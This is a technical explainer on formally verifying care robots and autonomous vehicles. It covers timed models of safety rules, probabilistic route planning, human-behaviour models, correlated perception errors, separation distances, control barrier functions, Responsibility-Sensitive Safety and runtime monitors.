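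A domain expert decided that the 60-second deadline was too strict, so the agreed change relaxed it. This seems the wrong fix, since a user who had fallen would wait longer for help because of a rule about putting on a coat. The rule about falls, as printed, also sets a one-minute limit, so the relaxed design could break that rule instead. Separate events for the two kinds of support call would have resolved the conflict without delaying either.

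The 60-second deadline also assumes that the telephone connects in time. In tock-CSP, the model's clock cannot pass a deadline until the required event occurs, so the model has no trace in which the telephone takes 70 seconds to connect. The proof that the robot obeys the rule about falls relies on this assumption.

Engineers can use the same translation to check more general properties. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes a language for stating, for example, that a design never deadlocks or that it can reach a given state. Checking that a state can be reached is a useful precaution because a design that can never register a fall trivially satisfies every rule about falls.

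### Proving that an agent chooses well

A RoboChart trace shows what a robot did, but the reader has to infer why. The rational agents that Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matt Webster verified in 2013 record their reasons as explicit beliefs and goals. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues extended the approach to ethical decisions. They built an agent that selects plans using a given ethical policy, and proved that it chooses the most ethical plan available, to the best of its beliefs.

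The inputs to such a proof are the agent program, the policy and the perceptions that the agent might receive. The model checker runs the program on every combination of perceptions and compares each chosen plan with the alternatives. It outputs either a confirmation or a run in which the agent chose a worse plan, along with the beliefs that led to the choice. With B for "the agent believes" and q ≻ p for "the policy ranks q as more ethical than p", the property looks like this:

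> □ (choose(p) ∧ B available(q) → ¬B(q ≻ p))

Suppose a care robot hears a crash from the bathroom. It can go in, call through the door or wait. Its policy ranks intruding on the user as bad and leaving her injured and alone as worse. The checker will find the mistake if the program makes the robot wait even when the robot believes that she is hurt and that it could go in, but it won't detect a microphone's failure to pick up the crash.

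An agent that never forms beliefs about its alternatives satisfies the formula trivially, so engineers also have to prove that the right perceptions lead to the right beliefs. For example, they have to prove that a robot that senses an open door believes it can go in.

The design is proved correct only relative to the policy. If the bathroom policy ranked privacy above preventing injury, the same checker would approve a robot that waited outside. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, note that some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution, and argue that eliciting values from stakeholders is not enough to guarantee that a system is correct.

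*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) studies a "governor" that assesses a robot's options and removes all but the most ethical. The robot simulates what would happen under each option. A proof can establish that the governor selects correctly among the predicted outcomes, but the robot may still choose a harmful action if the simulation wrongly predicts that a person will step aside.

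### Calculating the probability of success

Probabilistic model checking can calculate how often a robot will get stuck while crossing a cluttered kitchen. It uses a Markov model, in which the probability of each next step depends only on the current state. A discrete-time Markov chain has only probabilities, while a Markov decision process also has choices, such as which way the robot turns. A continuous-time Markov chain adds the rates at which steps happen, so engineers can calculate the probability of meeting a deadline. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (2025) uses such a chain to find the probability that a dressing robot picks up a garment within 90 seconds.

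*Towards Adaptive Planning of Assistive-care Robot Tasks* (Hamilton, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to a simulated version of the ALMI problem. It represented a five-room home as a graph with 30 locations. Each edge has a length and a risk level, which determines the probabilities that the robot crosses the edge (s), stays where it is for now (r), or fails catastrophically and ends the mission (f).

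For each trip, the planner finds the shortest route and the route that it estimates to be most likely to succeed. It then builds a Markov model of each and asks PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to evaluate the property

> Pmax=? [F (end & state = final)]

Here F means "eventually", so the query returns the maximum probability of eventually reaching the final state. The planner picks the route with the higher probability.

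The calculation for a single route can be done by hand. Let xₖ be the probability of reaching the end from the k-th location on the route. The robot either crosses to the next location or stays and tries again, so

> xₖ = s·xₖ₊₁ + r·xₖ, which gives xₖ = s/(s + f) · xₖ₊₁

Suppose a short route has five edges, each with s = 0.95, r = 0.04 and f = 0.01. Its probability of success is (0.95/0.96)⁵, or about 0.949. A detour of eight safer edges, each with s = 0.98, r = 0.019 and f = 0.001, succeeds with probability 0.992, so the planner would choose the detour.

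A model checker can also search for the best route itself. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes a clear trend towards generating policies, such as routes, from a specification instead of checking a fixed system. Hamilton and colleagues compared only two candidate routes because generating a full policy while the robot was running would have taken a lot of computation. PRISM's result is accurate for the two routes in the model, but a third route might be better than both.

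The model represents the user through the risk levels. The planner predicts her path and raises the risk on edges where she might meet the robot. In one example, this reduced the success probability of the robot's preferred route from 97 to 40 per cent, and the planner then found another route with about 96 per cent. The designers chose the scaling factor that produced the 40 per cent figure, rather than estimating it from how often people and robots actually collide.

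If its path is blocked or the risk is too high, the robot can ask the user to move to a predefined safe location. The planner assumes that she will cooperate and take the shortest path. To test what happens when she is less predictable, Hamilton and colleagues varied an uncertainty parameter from 0 to 1 and simulated 25,000 missions at each of 11 levels. Six of the levels gave these results:

| Uncertainty about the user's movement | Missions completed | Missions with at least one request to move |
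|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.82% | 45.48% |
| 0.3 | 98.63% | 53.56% |
| 0.5 | 95.92% | 50.69% |
| 0.7 | 91.75% | 44.55% |
| 0.9 | 88.44% | 33.35% |
| 1 | 88.54% | 24.34% |

Failures rose from about two in a thousand missions to more than one in ten. The robot paused whenever its estimated chance of a successful move fell below 0.9, and ten consecutive pauses also counted as a failed mission. The published figures don't separate these failures from catastrophic ones, so the table shows how useful the robot was more clearly than how safe it was.

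A predictable user was sometimes harder to work around. Among missions with five requests to move, 3 per cent succeeded at uncertainty 0, compared with 83 per cent at 0.3. In the difficult missions, the user was in the middle of the home, where she could move in many directions, and a more restless user was more likely to leave.

*The Growing Need for Assistive Robots* (Stefanakos, 2026) describes how the work developed into the adaptive planner published that year. His team ran simulations and tested a TIAGo robot, the model used in ALMI, in a home-like setting. As uncertainty increased, the planner favoured safer routes even if they were longer, and the robot paused when it found no safe option. Stefanakos reports that the robot operated safely even when the person didn't behave as predicted.

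He attributes collision avoidance in these cases to the robot's onboard sensors and safety mechanisms, and says the prediction mainly improves efficiency. The probability that PRISM calculates can therefore be used to choose between routes, but the person's physical safety depends on those sensors and mechanisms, which need their own evidence.

### How to model a person

In the most cautious model, the person can do anything at any moment. The dressing robot's user has roughly this freedom in the FDR model, which is how FDR found a dressing session that starts after the user has fallen. A proof using such a model doesn't depend on any theory of how people behave, but many useful properties become impossible to prove. If the user can stand in a doorway forever, no robot can be guaranteed to reach the kitchen. Engineers then have to add assumptions, for example that the user moves within a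 minute of being asked or cannot walk faster than a certain speed.

"Anything" is also limited to the events in the model. If the model has no event for a user grabbing the robot's arm, the checker does not test that case.

Probabilities are less demanding and let engineers distinguish common behaviour from rare behaviour, but estimating them requires data. If users moved aside after 180 of 200 requests, the estimated probability is 0.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.86 to 0.94. A model that uses only 0.9 leaves out this uncertainty, so engineers should rerun the check at both ends of the interval. An average can also hide differences between people, which matters because each robot lives with one user. Half the users might comply 99 per cent of the time and the other half 81 per cent.

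A Markov decision process can combine the two approaches. Engineers model the sensors with probabilities and leave the person's actions as choices, then calculate the minimum probability of success instead of the maximum. This minimum holds even if the person behaves as unhelpfully as the model allows.

Some behaviour depends on what happened earlier, which a fixed probability cannot capture. People get tired, for example. Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, included human physiology in their models by using hybrid automata. A hybrid automaton combines discrete states, such as walking and resting, with quantities that change continuously in each state. A simple model of fatigue F, on a scale from 0 to 1, might use these equations:

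> walking: dF/dt = λ(1 − F)
>
> resting: dF/dt = −μF

With λ = 0.05 and μ = 0.1 per minute, a user who starts fresh and follows a robot for 20 minutes reaches a fatigue level of 0.63. If the robot lets her rest for ten minutes halfway, she finishes at 0.48. If she has to stop at 0.6, the first plan fails and the second succeeds, although she walks for the same time in both.

Continuous quantities make exhaustive checking difficult, so Lestingi and colleagues used statistical model checking. Their tool, Uppaal, simulates the model many times and estimates the probability of a property from the share of runs that satisfy it. A standard bound gives the number of runs needed for the estimate to be within ε of the model's true probability, except with probability δ:

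> N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Estimating a probability to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence takes 18,445 runs, however large the model is. More runs only bring the estimate closer to the model's probability, so if λ is wrong for a particular patient, a million runs will still give a precise estimate that does not apply to that patient.

People also make mistakes in tasks they know well, and engineers can generate these mistakes systematically. They begin with a description of the task as the user should perform it, such as boiling water, adding pasta and turning off the hob. A generator then adds variants in which the user omits a step, repeats one or performs two in the wrong order. A task with six steps has six omissions, six repetitions and five swaps of neighbouring steps, or 17 variants. There are 136 ways to choose two of these, so engineers usually limit the number of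 errors in a run.

The resulting guarantee is easy to interpret: the robot follows its rules as long as the user makes at most k errors of the listed kinds. It requires no estimate of how often she makes them. Its weakness is that every error is defined relative to the correct task, so the model includes a user who forgets to turn off the hob but probably not one who decides to make soup instead.

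How well any of these models represents people has to be tested against observations. Hamilton and colleagues simulated both the person and the robot, so their figures show how the planner performs with a simulated user. A comparison with real users would need records of how often they refuse a request to move, which routes they take and how long they wait before losing patience.

### Three checks on a fallen person

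Under the repaired ALMI rule, R3′, whether the robot must call for help depends on whether a fallen user is responsive. Calinescu and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask "Are you okay?" and use a deep-learning component to check for a response. Suppose this check recognises an unresponsive person with probability 0.9. The robot performs it three times and calls for help if any check indicates that the user is unresponsive.

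If the errors are independent, the robot misses her only when all three checks fail:

> 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999

If the errors are fully shared, either all three checks succeed or all three fail, and the probability stays at 0.9. The robot then misses one unresponsive person in ten instead of one in a thousand.

Reality is probably somewhere between these extremes. A television may be on, and the speech recogniser may mistake a voice from it for a reply. Let c be the probability of such a common cause, which makes all the checks fail, and let q be the probability that a check fails by itself when there is no common cause. A single check still fails with probability 0.1, so c + (1 − c)q = 0.1, and the probability that at least one of three checks succeeds is

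> 1 − c − (1 − c)q³

| Share of a single check's errors that have a common cause | Probability that at least one of three checks succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.999 |
| One tenth | 0.989 |
| Half | 0.950 |
| All | 0.900 |

Even if only a tenth of the errors are shared, the robot misses about 11 people in a thousand, 11 times as many as if the errors were independent. Adding more checks barely helps, because it cannot reduce the misses below c, the rate of shared errors.

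Differences between users have a similar effect. If the check succeeds with probability 0.99 for half of users and 0.81 for the other half, the average is still 0.9. Three checks then miss 3.4 people in a thousand, even if the errors are independent for each user. Nearly all the people missed are in the second group.

This mistake is easy to make in a Markov model because the next step depends only on the current state. If the state records only that the robot is performing its second check, the model treats the checks as independent, which the engineer may never have decided to assume. Engineers can fix this by adding the common cause to the state, such as whether the television is on, and letting the error probability depend on it. They also need to measure how often every attempt fails when the check is repeated during the same fall, because the accuracy of a single check doesn't show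 how errors cluster.

If nothing is known about the dependence, the safe figure is 0.9, because at least one check succeeds whenever the first one does.

If one check is enough to classify a user as unresponsive, repeating the check misclassifies more responsive users. When each check has a 0.05 probability of this error, three independent checks make it at least once with probability 0.143, so one in seven responsive users would lose the protection that R3′ gives to a refusal. Requiring two of the three checks to agree reduces these false alarms to 0.7 per cent, but it also lowers the detection of unresponsive users to 97.2 per cent. If all three checks always make the same errors, both voting rules perform exactly like a single check.

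### Perception and running code

In all these proofs, perception appears as a ready-made value such as humanAssents or as a probability such as 0.9. The neural network that produces the value is usually missing. Verification of neural networks can establish properties of the network itself, most commonly that small changes to an input don't change its output. For a network f, an input x₀ and a tolerance ε, the property is

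> for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, f(x) = f(x₀)

A verifier checks every image in the neighbourhood of x₀, far more than anyone could test. If it succeeds, slight camera noise cannot turn "person on floor" into "empty floor" for that image. The proof doesn't establish that the original label was right, and a person under a blanket may look nothing like any image the engineers verified. Few people would know how to write a formula that is true of exactly the images that show an unresponsive person.

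For this reason, engineers often represent a network in a larger proof by its measured error rates. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* does this for the dressing robot's component that monitors the user's state. The robot can use a fast classifier with medium accuracy or a slower, more accurate one, and a Markov chain gives the probability of recognising each state correctly. *Probabilistic Model Checking* also mentions a framework that incorporates deep-learning perception.

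The two kinds of evidence can support each other. Suppose a classifier is right on 90 per cent of test images, and 80 per cent of the images pass a robustness check. The classifier is right on 96 per cent of those that pass and 66 per cent of those that fail. The robot could then act on an image that passes and look again when one fails. These rates come from test images, so they may not hold in a darker home.

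The running code may also differ from the verified design. Generating the code from the design prevents a programmer from introducing a wrong transition by hand, but the translator must be correct too, and some of the code isn't generated. In the dressing robot's design, for example, CallSupport is an operation of the robot's platform. The model specifies when the robot invokes it and how long it may take, but other software does the dialling.

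*Formally Verified Animation for RoboChart using Interaction Trees* (2023) narrows the gap by giving RoboChart a mathematical meaning that a computer can execute directly, so engineers can run the design and watch how it responds to events. The method represents the design symbolically, which avoids the explosion in the number of states that limits FDR. However, it focuses on deterministic designs, and an animation explores only the runs that somebody tries.

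*AS2FM* (2025) presents a method for checking robots that use ROS 2, a widely used framework for robot software. The method translates a full model of the control system into a network of Markov decision processes for statistical model checking. Engineers can then examine how the parts of the control system work together, including parts that a model of the decision-making alone would omit. Because the result is an estimate from sampled runs, it cannot rule out rare failures, whereas an exhaustive check of a smaller model could.

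Timing is hard to carry over from the model to the code. Calinescu and colleagues point out that robots process sensor data in fractions of a second, while a user's consent may need renewing only after days or weeks. In a SLEEC rule, humanAssents is a value the robot can read at any moment. The programmer has to decide how long an answer remains valid and what the robot should do if the user falls while it is asking for consent again.

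## Bounding a robot's motion and force near people

In the home tests that Stefanakos described, the planner chose the routes, but onboard sensors and safety mechanisms prevented collisions. Such a mechanism can't simply check the rule "do not hit the person", because it would detect a violation only after the collision. Engineers therefore replace the rule with a stricter condition that the robot can check many times a second. A robot that meets this condition can always stop in time, so the condition serves as the invariant of a safety proof.

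### Keeping a distance

The most established version of this condition is used in factories. Under speed and separation monitoring, a robot must stay far enough from every person to stop before they can make contact. The formula for this distance comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares that specification with the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. The new edition incorporates much of the specification and puts the separation formulas in a normative annex, which anyone claiming to meet the standard must follow.

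For constant speeds, the protective separation distance is

> Sₚ = vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣTᵣ + Sₛ + C + Zₕ + Zᵣ

The terms have these meanings:

- vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) is how far the person can move towards the robot during its reaction time Tᵣ and stopping time Tₛ. If the system doesn't measure her speed vₕ, it uses 1.6 m/s.
- vᵣTᵣ is how far the robot, moving at speed vᵣ, travels before it starts to brake.
- Sₛ is how far it travels while braking.
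- C is how far a part of the body can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it.
- Zₕ and Zᵣ are the errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose an arm moves towards a user at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes evenly to a halt in another 0.3 seconds, which takes 0.15 m. With 0.1 m for C and 0.06 m for the two position errors, the distance is

> Sₚ = 1.6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.1 + 0.06 = 1.05 m

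The person's own movement accounts for 0.64 m of this.

Published separation distances vary widely and need checking. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives about 0.8 m for a small arm moving at 0.5 m/s. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives only 0.236 m for an arm moving at 5 m/s, before adding C and the error in the person's position. That example assumes the arm stops within 100 milliseconds and 50 mm, but an arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s in that time travels 250 mm, which raises the distance to 0.436 m. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) uses half the robot's top speed to account for braking. This is right for even braking but too low for the reaction time, when the robot is still moving at full speed.

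A controller can also use the formula in reverse, to find the highest speed the robot may have at the current distance S. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) derives a limit of this kind. If b is the robot's deceleration and D is the sum of C and the position errors, the limit is

> v ≤ √(vₕ² + (bTᵣ)² + 2b(S − D)) − bTᵣ − vₕ

For the arm in the example, it gives these speeds:

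| Distance to the person | Highest permitted speed towards her |
|---|---|
| 2.00 m | 1.93 m/s |
| 1.05 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 0.65 m | 0.50 m/s |
| 0.50 m | 0.29 m/s |
| 0.32 m | 0 |

Simpler systems divide the floor into zones. In *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), the robot runs at full speed while the person is in the green zone, slows down when she enters the yellow one and stops when she enters the red one.

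According to Hartmann and colleagues, Part 1 of the 2025 standard excludes healthcare robots, service robots that interact with the public, consumer products for domestic use and equipment for lifting people. The maker of a care robot can use the formula but has to justify the values chosen for frail users in small rooms.

### Limiting the force of contact

A robot that helps someone into a coat cannot stay a metre away from her. Power and force limiting, the alternative in ISO/TS 15066, allows a moving robot to touch a person as long as the contact transfers little enough energy. It treats the part of the body that the robot touches as a spring with stiffness k, which can take a force of at most F. Compressing the spring to that force stores an energy of F²/(2k), so the speed at impact must satisfy

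> ½μv² ≤ F²/(2k), where μ = mᵣmₕ/(mᵣ + mₕ)

Here mᵣ and mₕ are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. With the illustrative values F = 100 N, k = 25 N/mm, mᵣ = 6 kg and mₕ = 3 kg, the energy limit is 0.2 joules and the speed limit is 0.45 m/s. If the body part is against a wall and cannot recoil, μ rises to the robot's 6 kg and the speed limit falls to 0.26 m/s.

A separation limit depends on sensing where the person is, while a force limit works even if the robot hasn't detected them. But the right force limit depends on which part of the person's body the robot will touch and what the robot is carrying. The same force is much more harmful from a pair of scissors than from a padded forearm, which is why ISO/TS 15066 limits pressure as well as force.

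### Checking everywhere the person could be

The separation formula reduces a room to one distance. It can stop an arm that is about to move safely past a person, because it ignores the arm's path. Online reachability checking takes the path into account. In each cycle, the robot does the following:

1. It measures the person's position, with a known bound on the error.
2. It plans the next short piece of its intended motion, followed by a manoeuvre that brings it to a stop.
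3. It computes all the space that any part of her body could occupy before the robot has stopped, given a maximum human speed.
4. It computes the space that the robot itself would sweep through.
5. If the two never overlap, it accepts the new motion. Otherwise it executes the stopping manoeuvre that it verified in the previous cycle.

The proof is by induction. The robot starts at rest, which counts as safe, and accepts a new motion only if a verified stop follows it, so it always has a verified stop available. That stop remains valid even if the person does something unexpected, because the check covered everything the person could do before the robot came to rest.

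Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, applied this method to a simulated six-joint arm controlled by a neural network that learned by trial and error. The network set a new target five times a second, while the checker ran 250 times a second and took half a millisecond per check on average. Thumm and Althoff call the checker a safety shield, a name also used for enforcers built from temporal logic. They represented the arm and the person as capsules (cylinders with rounded ends) because a computer can quickly test whether two capsules intersect. They assumed that no human joint moves faster than 2 m/s.

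The simulated person was a motion-capture recording of someone walking up to a table and using a wrench. The researchers varied his position by up to 20 cm in each direction and his starting time by up to a second. When the arm had to reach random targets, the network caused a dangerous collision in about 20 per cent of episodes without the checker and in none with it. Both versions reached the target in about 65 per cent of episodes by the end of training.

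In a harder task, the person always blocked the shortest path. The unchecked network still collided in about a quarter of episodes late in training and never learned to reach the target, whereas the checked network learned to go around the person. Each collision ended the episode, so preventing collisions probably gave the checked network more chances to find the longer route.

These results come from a single recorded movement with random shifts, and the guarantee assumes that the arm follows its planned trajectory exactly. The recording shows how useful the arm can be around a person, but it provides little evidence about what happens when somebody moves faster than 2 m/s.

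For road vehicles, *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek et al., 2020) verifies legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. In tests on critical urban scenarios recorded in real traffic, the car executed only safe trajectories, even when its planner was unaware of other road users.

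Pek and Althoff describe the same approach in more detail in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*. An ordinary planner proposes a comfortable trajectory based on what other road users will most likely do. The checker computes everything those road users could legally do and finds the last moment when the car could still brake or swerve to safety. It then attaches an emergency trajectory that starts at that point and ends in a state where the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place.

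They carried out 127 test drives in a BMW 7-series. In one experiment, a malicious planner chose random speeds and weaved from side to side, and the emergency trajectory stopped the car in front of a foam dummy. In others, the car swerved around a simulated vehicle that cut in or a foam pedestrian whose movement into the road was simulated. The car remained safe in every drive. These results show that a real car can follow the emergency trajectories, but they provide less evidence that it would correctly perceive a real pedestrian.

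*SanDRA* (2025) applies a similar check to driving decisions made by a language model. It takes the states the car can reach, removes those that other vehicles could occupy, and computes emergency trajectories in parallel. The proof covers the trajectory the car executes, so it doesn't depend on the language model making good choices.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns the safety condition into a limit on how quickly the robot may approach danger. Let x be the state of the robot and its surroundings, and let u be the command to the motors, with

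> dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

Engineers choose a function h that is at least zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. It is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, the motors can carry out some command u for which

> ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes. The function α is zero at zero and increases with h, so h may fall quickly when the robot is far from danger but cannot fall at all once it reaches zero. At each moment, the controller picks the command closest to the planner's that satisfies the inequality. A robot that starts in a safe state stays in safe states as long as its motion matches the model.

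For an arm whose motors control its speed directly, h could be the distance to the person minus 0.3 m. Let α(h) be 2h per second. If the person approaches at speed p, the arm's speed v towards her must satisfy

> v ≤ 2h − p

At a distance of 1.05 m, h is 0.75 m. The arm may approach a stationary person at up to 1.5 m/s, but if she walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, it has to retreat at 0.1 m/s. An arm that is against a wall cannot retreat, so this h is not a control barrier function for that room.

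Distance alone is also not enough if the motors control acceleration, because braking takes time to affect distance. A better choice is h = S − Sₚ(v), the actual distance minus the separation distance needed at the current speed. The arm then slows gradually as it nears the limit. With this method, the robot doesn't have to compute a complete stopping manoeuvre in every cycle, but engineers have to find a suitable h in advance, which is hard for an arm with many joints near several moving people.

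### Following distances for cars

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They argued that test driving alone could not establish that a car is safe enough. Showing a fatality rate of one in a billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. They proposed rules that could be used to prove safety, including not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is limited.

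The rule about hitting from behind requires a minimum following distance. Let v and w be the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ the rear car's response time. During this time it may accelerate at up to a, and afterwards it brakes at b or more. The front car brakes at B at most. The minimum distance is

> d = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B))

The first two terms give the distance the rear car travels during its response time, the third its braking distance, and the last the distance the front car covers before it stops. With both cars at 20 m/s, ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², the required distance is 40.4 m, or about two seconds of driving. If the rear car could also be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², 12.8 m would be enough. If it had to allow for the front car stopping instantly, it would need 65.4 m.

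When the gap becomes too small, the rear car has to make the "proper response", which is to accelerate at no more than a during the response time and then brake at b or more until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always responds this way never hits the car in front, as long as that car brakes no harder than B and does not reverse. They want regulators to set the parameters, because these determine what drivers may assume about each other.

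*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the distances for two cars travelling in the same direction and for two cars heading towards each other, where the cars share the duty to brake. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) states an assumption that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left implicit, that nothing else intervenes in the scene, and calls it "no comet". It also notes that proper responses can be harsh on passengers and increase fuel consumption.

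### Colliding and causing a collision

No car in traffic can guarantee that it will never be in a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the example of a car surrounded by others on a motorway, which can do nothing if one of them drives into it. Avoiding that situation altogether would mean staying in the car park. They therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident. In temporal logic, the two properties are

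> □ ¬collision
>
> □ (collision → another road user broke a rule)

A trace that ends in a fatal crash can satisfy the second. The guarantees described so far also differ in what they assume and which collisions they still allow:

| Guarantee | Assumption about others | Contact it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Thumm and Althoff: the arm is at rest before any contact | No human joint moves faster than 2 m/s | A person walks into the stopped arm |
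| Pek and colleagues: the car never causes an accident | Other road users obey the traffic rules | Someone breaks a rule and is hit |
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues: the rear car never hits the front car | The front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B | Another car hits the rear car from behind |

Ron Chrisley, a cognitive scientist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*, objected that legal safety would be little comfort to a victim's family if the car could have avoided the collision by expecting people to break the rules. Pek and Althoff similarly criticize Responsibility-Sensitive Safety because other drivers may not follow its common-sense rules. Their method can adjust its predictions when it detects a violation, but that doesn't help if the first one happens at close range.

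Fault is an even weaker basis for a guarantee in the home than on the road. Drivers have passed a test on traffic rules, but a care robot's user has not agreed to any such rules, and a person with dementia who grabs the robot's arm has not broken one. A care robot therefore needs a guarantee based on what people are physically able to do.

### What the bounds cost

An idle robot meets every safety requirement, so each bound has to be judged by how much useful movement it allows. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* points out that the safest way to join a motorway is to wait until no other vehicle is near, but a car that did this might never join a busy motorway.

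Pek and Althoff measured how often their checker would intervene by running it on recordings of a person driving a 17 km route four times in afternoon traffic. In the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64 per cent) ended in rejection. If the checks were evenly spaced, this amounts to about 23 seconds of a 23-minute drive. Manual review found that 47 of the rejections were justified, mostly because the driver was too close to the car in front. The other 54 were false alarms, including 33 caused by right-of-way rules missing from the model and 14 caused by numerical failures in the planner. The longest false alarm would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30 per cent.

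Experts who commented on the paper by Pek and colleagues expected more disruption to driving. Benjamin Heydecker of University College London predicted low speeds and stop-go driving. John McDermid of the University of York pointed to a scenario in which the car would spend more than half its time on emergency trajectories, which could annoy or even endanger other drivers. The two results are compatible because the paper used scenarios chosen to be critical, which are a small part of an ordinary commute. Because recorded traffic does not respond to the car, neither result shows what would happen if the checker's interventions changed how surrounding traffic behaved.

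Passengers may welcome some of the caution. Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, reports that participants in a study of adaptive cruise control felt safer and more comfortable with the checker.

Thumm and Althoff's arm ran out of time in about 25 per cent of episodes with random targets, mostly because the person was blocking the way. The unchecked network did no better overall, so the checker did little to reduce performance in this experiment.

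### When the assumptions fail

Each assumption behind a bound corresponds to a number, so engineers can see how much depends on it. For the arm that needed 1.05 m, changing one value at a time gives:

| Change | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| None | 1.05 m |
| Error in the person's position 0.2 m larger | 1.25 m |
| Person moves at 2.5 m/s instead of 1.6 | 1.41 m |
| Reaction takes 0.3 s instead of 0.1 | 1.57 m |
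| Brakes half as strong | 1.68 m |

Weak brakes matter most here because they lengthen both the robot's path and the time the person has to approach. Stopping gently has the same effect. With the emergency limits that Thumm and Althoff used, a joint at top speed takes about 0.23 seconds to stop, and a person moving at 2 m/s covers 0.45 m in that time. With the limits for normal motion, the joint would take 1.13 seconds to stop and the person would cover 2.3 m. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes the same trade-off between gentle and quick stops for cars and uses an emergency deceleration of 4 m/s².

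The maximum human speed is a questionable assumption for a care robot, because falls are among the events it is there to deal with. Anything that drops one metre reaches 4.4 m/s, so a falling user can easily exceed both 1.6 and 2 m/s. Pek and Althoff also assume that pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s, which a running child exceeds. Raising the limit restores the guarantee but makes the robot stop more often. Some systems instead widen their prediction only when a person's behaviour becomes uncertain.

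Sensor coverage is harder to express as a distance. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects an obstacle as soon as it enters the field of view, but a child behind a parked van is outside that field. The car therefore has to slow down enough to allow for somebody emerging from any hidden area. McDermid also warned that if the planner and the checker use the same sensors, both will miss the same pedestrian.

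All these methods also assume that a stopped machine is harmless. In Thumm and Althoff's experiment with random targets, about 10 per cent of episodes ended with the person walking into the stationary arm, which they count as a "safe collision". It probably is safe for a factory worker, but a frail user could break a hip on an arm that has stopped across her path, and an arm that stops while holding her sleeve may pull her over. Harold Thimbleby of Swansea University made the same point about cars, which are clearly in danger when stopped on a motorway. Harm can also continue after a stop, as it did in a driverless-car accident in San Francisco in 2023.

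Stopping is therefore a safe fallback only in places and positions where engineers have shown it to be safe. If a robot is supporting someone's weight, the verified manoeuvre must end with that person seated or steady on their feet, and the checker must confirm that the robot can still complete it before allowing the next movement.

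## How a runtime monitor reaches a verdict

A motion checker only has to evaluate the present and the next few seconds. Checking the rule about falls also requires memory, because whether the robot has broken it at 10:04 depends on what happened at 10:00. A runtime monitor stores just enough of the past to report, after each event, whether the specification is violated, satisfied or still undecided.

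The verdict depends on how the run could continue. Let u be the record so far, and P the set of traces that satisfy the specification. For a monitor that sees every event and assumes nothing about the system, the definition given by Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, amounts to this:

> satisfied, if uw ∈ P for every continuation w
>
> violated, if uw ∉ P for every continuation w
>
> undecided, otherwise

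A monitor cannot check infinitely many continuations while the robot waits, so a tool accounts for them in advance by turning the formula into an automaton.

### From formula to automaton

The tool first translates the formula and its negation into two automata that read infinite traces. In each automaton, it marks the states from which some infinite continuation is accepted. It then builds a single machine that tracks every state each automaton could be in. If the automaton for the formula can no longer be in a marked state, no continuation can satisfy the formula, and the verdict is "violated". If this is true of the automaton for the negation, the verdict is "satisfied". Otherwise the verdict is "undecided".

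While the robot runs, the monitor only looks up its next state after each event, which takes very little time. However, the size of the monitor's state machine can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, according to *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025).

The rule about falls needs only a simple machine. Suppose the user is unresponsive, so the robot must call for help within four minutes. With a one-second clock, the monitor starts in an idle state and begins a countdown from 240 when the user falls. A call returns it to idle. If the countdown reaches zero without a call, the monitor enters a "violated" state and stays there. If the fall happens at 0:00, the verdicts are:

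| Time and event | Verdict on this fall | Verdict on the standing rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10, the robot calls | Satisfied | Undecided |
| 3:59, no call so far | Undecided | Undecided |
| 4:00, no call so far | Violated | Violated |

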